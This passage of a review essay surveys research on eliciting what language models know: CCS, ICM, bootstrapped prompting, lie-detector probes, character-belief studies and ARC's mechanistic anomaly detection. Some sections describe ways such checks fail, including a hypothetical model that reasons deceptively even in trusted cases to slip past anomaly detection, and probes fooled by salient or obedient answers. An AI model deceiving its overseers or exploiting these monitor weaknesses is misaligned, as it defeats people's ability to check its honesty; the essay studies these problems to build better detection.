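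This explanation doesn't cover the third experiment, where Alice gives no opinion on the last text. But Varma mentioned another possibility in the interview: a probe may learn which word the model is about to predict. The prompts make the model more likely to predict Alice's answer. In the second experiment everybody copies her, and in the third the final line begins "Alice says", so her wrong answer is the correct continuation.

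Which explanation is right makes little difference to CCS as a practical tool, because the method was supposed to recover the truth even when a model's output is misleading, and with these prompts it didn't. The explanation matters more for the broader claim that unsupervised methods will confuse a model's knowledge with that of the characters it simulates. The experiments are compatible with that claim but don't establish it. Farquhar and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence, using false beliefs associated with political views, and didn't find it.

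### Labels that predict each other

Chinchilla and T5 are old models, and CCS is an early method. The best-known later method comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose co-authors include Collin Burns. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset and then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels D is

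U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is *mutual predictability*. ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and takes the log-probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

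The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step ICM picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts from the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on checking school maths (the GSM8K dataset), spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 models and chose the best-performing layer for CCS.

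| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Each supplied label for Alpaca came from a single crowdworker, which may be why ICM did better than those labels. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

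These results are far better than any CCS achieved. Wen and colleagues accept the criticism that many prominent features are logically consistent, and present mutual predictability as the answer. But mutual predictability, as they define it, rewards any single concept that the model can pick up from examples, including "the text ends in Banana".

Results from ICM's developers support this. Removing the contradiction term often did little harm to ICM's best results, although it made the search more likely to end in a useless answer, such as the same label for everything. They regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. They also built a task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem has to do with the sun. So ICM too finds only what is salient to the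 model. The poem test doesn't show what happens when the right concept is available but another is more salient.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. It treats ICM and several related methods as ways of finding the behaviour to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, and argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for choosing that behaviour. This supports ICM only when the true pattern is also the one the model rates most likely.

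### The test on Llama 3.1

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that situation. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM, a related method that needs more compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, those labels are added to its next prompt, and it labels again. In an earlier comparison, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested CCS, PCA, and probes trained with labels on the easier task of comparing the size of numbers.

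Each example in the first dataset pairs a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They attribute the difference to the professor's view being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve results when the prompt mentioned the professor.

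The other datasets contain competing features that nobody inserted. Each political statement in LIAR has two unrelated labels, one for whether it is factually correct and one for whether it leans left or right. Every method's answers matched the leaning better than the facts when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt was about the facts. On a set of online comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting detected toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was only about explicitness.

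Canavan and colleagues had hoped that ensembles of 128 or 256 probes would help, because the truth may be among the salient features even if it isn't the most salient. They weighted each probe either by how far it agreed with the rest or by its accuracy on the easy task. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA directions matched the facts better than the political leaning, but they didn't solve the problem with the online comments.

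A further test, on Llama 3.1 70B, mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. The measure is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score, and 50% if the scores for opinions are spread out exactly like those for maths. Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%. CCS had largely learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct, as the team reports in its summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

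So the 2023 finding holds for several newer methods and a newer family of models, with distractions much closer to real data than "Banana". But the Llama models had no instruction training, so these tests don't check Varma's expectation that such training makes models harder to distract. The tests also left out methods that retrain the model on its own labels, as ICM does in its strongest results.

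The method in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using questions whose right answers are already known. CCS was attractive partly because it didn't need those answers. The newer method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it is being honest. For each question, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, then averages the differences to get a direction. On a new question, it picks the option that lies furthest along that direction. A professor's randomly chosen favourite would mostly cancel out of the average, because it would be the right option no more often than chance.

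## Whether a model's own knowledge can be told from knowledge it simulates

Farquhar and colleagues expect that better unsupervised methods could learn to ignore a stray "Banana". They worry more about features that do represent beliefs, but somebody else's. Language models predict text by people who disagree with one another, so a model may contain the beliefs of many simulated agents, the people and characters it represents in order to predict what they will write. The argument has three premises:

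1. Capable models represent the beliefs of other agents.
2. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.
3. A consistency test examines only how answers fit together, so it can't separate two sets of answers that are equally consistent.

It follows that no test of consistency alone can pick out the model's own knowledge.

In support of the first premise, they point out that anyone predicting internet text would benefit from knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Varma gave Filan the example of a text that makes a claim Republicans endorse and Democrats reject, so that the model infers a Republican author. If the next claim is false but Republicans believe it, the activations may contain both the fact that it is false and the Republican view that it is true. Varma thought it unclear which would be more salient.

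The second premise is easy to accept for negation consistency. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat also thinks it isn't round. A stricter test might require that anyone who believes A, and that A implies B, also believes B. Most people would fail this test at times, so it would rule out many simulated humans. But a model can also simulate agents that reason better than people, and its own beliefs might fail the test too. In a post about their paper, the Google team suspect that even a superintelligence wouldn't have a mostly coherent set of probabilities, because finding one would take too much computation.

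In the hardest case, the simulated agent is almost identical to the model. A careful reasoner who believes something will often consider what the world would be like if it were false. For example, ARC's predictor might conclude that the diamond is gone, then check this by working out a world in which the diamond is still there, including why the footage looks as it does. The two sets of beliefs are equally coherent and agree on nearly everything except the question the owner wants answered, so neither coherence nor labels on other questions would tell them apart.

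Filan called this "a pretty nice impossibility proof", provided that the model represents both, but nobody has shown that networks store such imagined worlds in a form that a simple probe can read.

### Burns's short list

Collin Burns anticipated this problem in December 2022 and thought it could be solved. He expected a future superhuman model to represent only a few truth-like features. Features for whether a statement is true, and for whether a human would think it true, would often be useful to the model. A feature for whether Bill Gates would think it true would rarely be useful unless the prompt mentioned him. A researcher could therefore list the candidate features by finding one probe with a low CCS loss, then another whose answers don't correlate with the first, and so on.

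Burns also expected the model's own belief to be on the list. If a prompt contains a series of very hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor should also answer the next question correctly if it knows the answer. Representing whether the text so far is true helps it do this.

Burns guessed that choosing from the list would then usually take one to three bits of information, enough to distinguish between two and eight candidates. To tell the model's belief from a human's, he suggested asking questions that no human can answer. The feature representing human belief should stay near 50%, while the one representing the model's own belief should show confidence. A simulated deceiver would be harder to identify, but it would have to keep track of its own lies, and a researcher could look for signs of this in the activations.

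The test for uncertainty works only if people realise they don't know. In ARC's vault, a person who sees the faked footage is confident the diamond is safe, so the human simulator would pass. A simulated superhuman agent would pass too.

Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea that the list is short. A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, so it has room for the beliefs of many agents. Some of these beliefs, and possibly the model's own, may appear only with a particular prompt. Farquhar and colleagues admit in their post that they have no solid evidence against a short list. But they also see no objective way to choose from one, since a simulated agent could agree with human labels on most of a dataset. They regard this as one of their main disagreements with the developers of CCS.

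### Whether a base model has knowledge of its own

A commenter on the post questioned whether a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, such as Chinchilla, has any knowledge of its own. In the commenter's view, such a model only simulates human writers, so it has no secret knowledge for a direct translator to report. The closest thing would be the average opinion of all humans, before the model adjusts it for whoever is writing. The commenter would look for this about halfway through the layers, and thought that a model might acquire its own knowledge only when further training turns it into a consistent assistant.

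If that is right, Chinchilla had no opinion of its own for a CCS probe to miss when the probe found Alice's. But Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" in a modest sense, to mean something in the weights that leads to consistently successful predictions, and they want access to it. Even someone who wants only true predictions must decide which of the simulated agents to trust. So the objection changes what researchers should call what they are looking for, but doesn't make it easier to find.

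### The failed political experiment and the authors' odds

The team tried to get CCS to find the beliefs of a political group. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether the probes picked up those beliefs. Instead they got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

The researchers offered several explanations for the failed experiment. The hypothesis might be wrong, Chinchilla might be too weak to detect the pattern, or their code might contain a bug. They knew that some probes had failed to generalize from the training examples to the examples used to interpret the probes. Their confidence in the hypothesis fell somewhat, but most of them still gave it a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. That is a lot of confidence after such a result, and it has to come mainly from the argument about simulated agents.

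Five of the six authors thought it more than 95% likely that CCS won't directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. They put the likelihood at 70% for unsupervised consistency methods in general.

CCS changed little for worst-case ELK, because ARC had already described the "look consistent game". Varma and his colleagues concluded that CCS provides no positive evidence for average-case ELK, where they also expect simulated beliefs to cause trouble. They think a full solution to ELK is between extremely difficult and practically impossible, but that partial solutions are achievable.

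The obvious alternative is to train probes with labels. Labels can exclude distractions like "Banana", but they bring back the problem of labelling what a *model* knows, especially when it knows more than people do. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether the supervised or unsupervised approach faces the harder problem.

In a 2024 conversation with Filan, Varma was fairly hopeful about combining consistency checks with labels for cases where researchers know the truth. Each time they caught a probe failing, they would collect better labels for that situation, so the probe would never have to generalise very far. He expected this to work "pretty well up to some point". Beyond that point, a model might rely on concepts with no short description in human language, and it would have no need to store them in a form that is easy to put into words. A linear probe might then miss them. More powerful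 models would also simulate more agents, which made him more pessimistic about consistency checks.

Varma also thought the network's structure might help distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. A model may have to work out what is true before it can work out what somebody believes about it. If so, truth should appear in earlier layers, and shorter circuits (chains of computation inside the network) should suffice to compute it. He thought this worth studying but knew of no established difference that a method could use. ARC's counterexamples to penalizing late variables and long computations also apply here.

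### What would change their minds

The team named three results that would make them much more hopeful about unsupervised consistency methods. The first is showing from a model's internal workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates. The second is an unsupervised loss with a strong argument that it will find the model's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found.

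Researchers have made the most progress on how models encode beliefs. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. In a dataset of sums, for example, the model learns to answer correctly for Alice, but for Bob it accepts a sum only when the first digit is too high by one, as in 12 + 25 = 47.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the right answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on those prompts. They differ on Bob's prompts, where probes on later layers sometimes followed the output but most probes on the middle layers did not. This fits Varma's suggestion about earlier layers.

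Mallen and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe 1, and a probe that ranks everything backwards 0. They then calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is the score of one trained and tested on correct labels in Alice's prompts. When probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the test questions were not harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

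The best probe used labels. CCS, which is unsupervised, recovered 54% when it trained only on Alice's easy questions but 15% when it trained on all questions, including Bob's, even though an unsupervised method should benefit from being able to use every question. However, CCS probes rarely switched to following the model's output, so Mallen and colleagues suggest building this tendency into a method that uses labels.

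Bob isn't much of a simulated agent, though, because his errors follow simple rules that the model learned in fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 use characters with richer views. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes trained on labelled data to score false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

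Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. The direction that separated what a character would believe from other falsehoods was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is some of the best evidence that a model can encode a character's beliefs separately from the truth.

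The separation wasn't complete, because characters' false beliefs still scored higher than similar falsehoods the characters would have rejected. It also depended on training. Deeper character training, which included fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.12. "Emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave much more widely, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

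von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that such confusions are common. They collected answers from three models, both as a normal assistant and as characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested could tell the true answers from the false ones. But the prompt alone gave the answer away, because every false answer came with a character's prompt. They therefore put both answers after the character's prompt, and several probes did worse than guessing.

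To find out why, they built tests in which truth goes against some other feature. In one, the instruction is to put the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes preferred the obedient answer. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. In this data, neither obedience nor likelihood can stand in for truth. These are some of the AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B:

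| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts and ordered wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

So a linear probe can separate the assistant's beliefs from a character's, at least on these questions. This is encouraging for average-case ELK, but the method relies heavily on labels. A list of known distractions may also be incomplete. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

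The same study comes close to an objective check on whether a probe has found the model's own belief. It defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, and tests this by sampling five answers, which anyone can repeat. But the assistant is itself a persona, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question it answered wrongly. Their test therefore can't distinguish what the model believes from what is true or what most people think is true. The test also can't help when nobody trusts the model's ordinary answers, which is the situation ELK is about.

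Progress has been weakest on an unsupervised loss. Relative consistency and mutual predictability, the ideas behind two of the later methods, can favour a salient feature that isn't truth. Neither comes with an argument that it would select the model's own knowledge over that of an equally coherent simulated agent. Canavan and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 suggest that the practical problem also remains.

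### Looking for an abnormal reason

ARC's own approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks only whether the model makes a prediction for the usual reason, so it no longer needs to identify the model's beliefs.

ARC would start with trusted cases and try to explain, in terms of the network's weights, why the network predicts footage of a safe diamond. In a new case, ARC would check whether some part of that explanation still accounts for almost all the trusted predictions but not for the new one. If so, the new prediction may have a different cause, and ARC would treat it as suspicious.

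Varma raised two counterexamples in the comments on Christiano's 2022 post. In one, the model has read about the method and reasons deceptively even in the trusted cases, so deception is part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that if the model always decides to tell the truth in those cases, a partial explanation can replace its deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth". That partial explanation still covers the trusted cases but fails when the model decides to lie, and ARC would notice the failure.

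In Varma's other example, the model relies on an alien idea of what it means for an object to stay the same, and a robber exploits the difference between that idea and ours. Christiano had no direct rebuttal, but he asked how a network would implement such an idea and thought it quite plausible that no concrete example exists. He also said nobody could settle the question without a satisfactory definition of "explanation". Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Varma on the knowledge bottleneck, complained in the same discussion that the approach was unfalsifiable.

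The method also fails if no efficient procedure can tell two different causes apart. Christiano's example is a test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians have efficient ways to tell primes from numbers like 561, and Christiano knew of no clear case where telling two causes apart efficiently was impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that even an exotic exception would matter, because ARC wants methods that work in the worst case.

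Researchers have also tried simpler detectors. Mallen and colleagues used the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions to establish a normal pattern, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a wider range of detectors and found that they worked very well on some tasks but that high-stakes uses would probably need better ones. These detectors look for statistical outliers and don't explain the network's behaviour in ARC's sense.

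ARC has since concentrated on producing such explanations. In 2025, *Competing with sampling* set a more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs more accurately by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. In 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success for simple, wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network instead of running it on particular inputs. ARC has not yet extended this result to trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director planned to spend six months finding explanations and using them to detect misalignment, and called the project "an ambitious bet".
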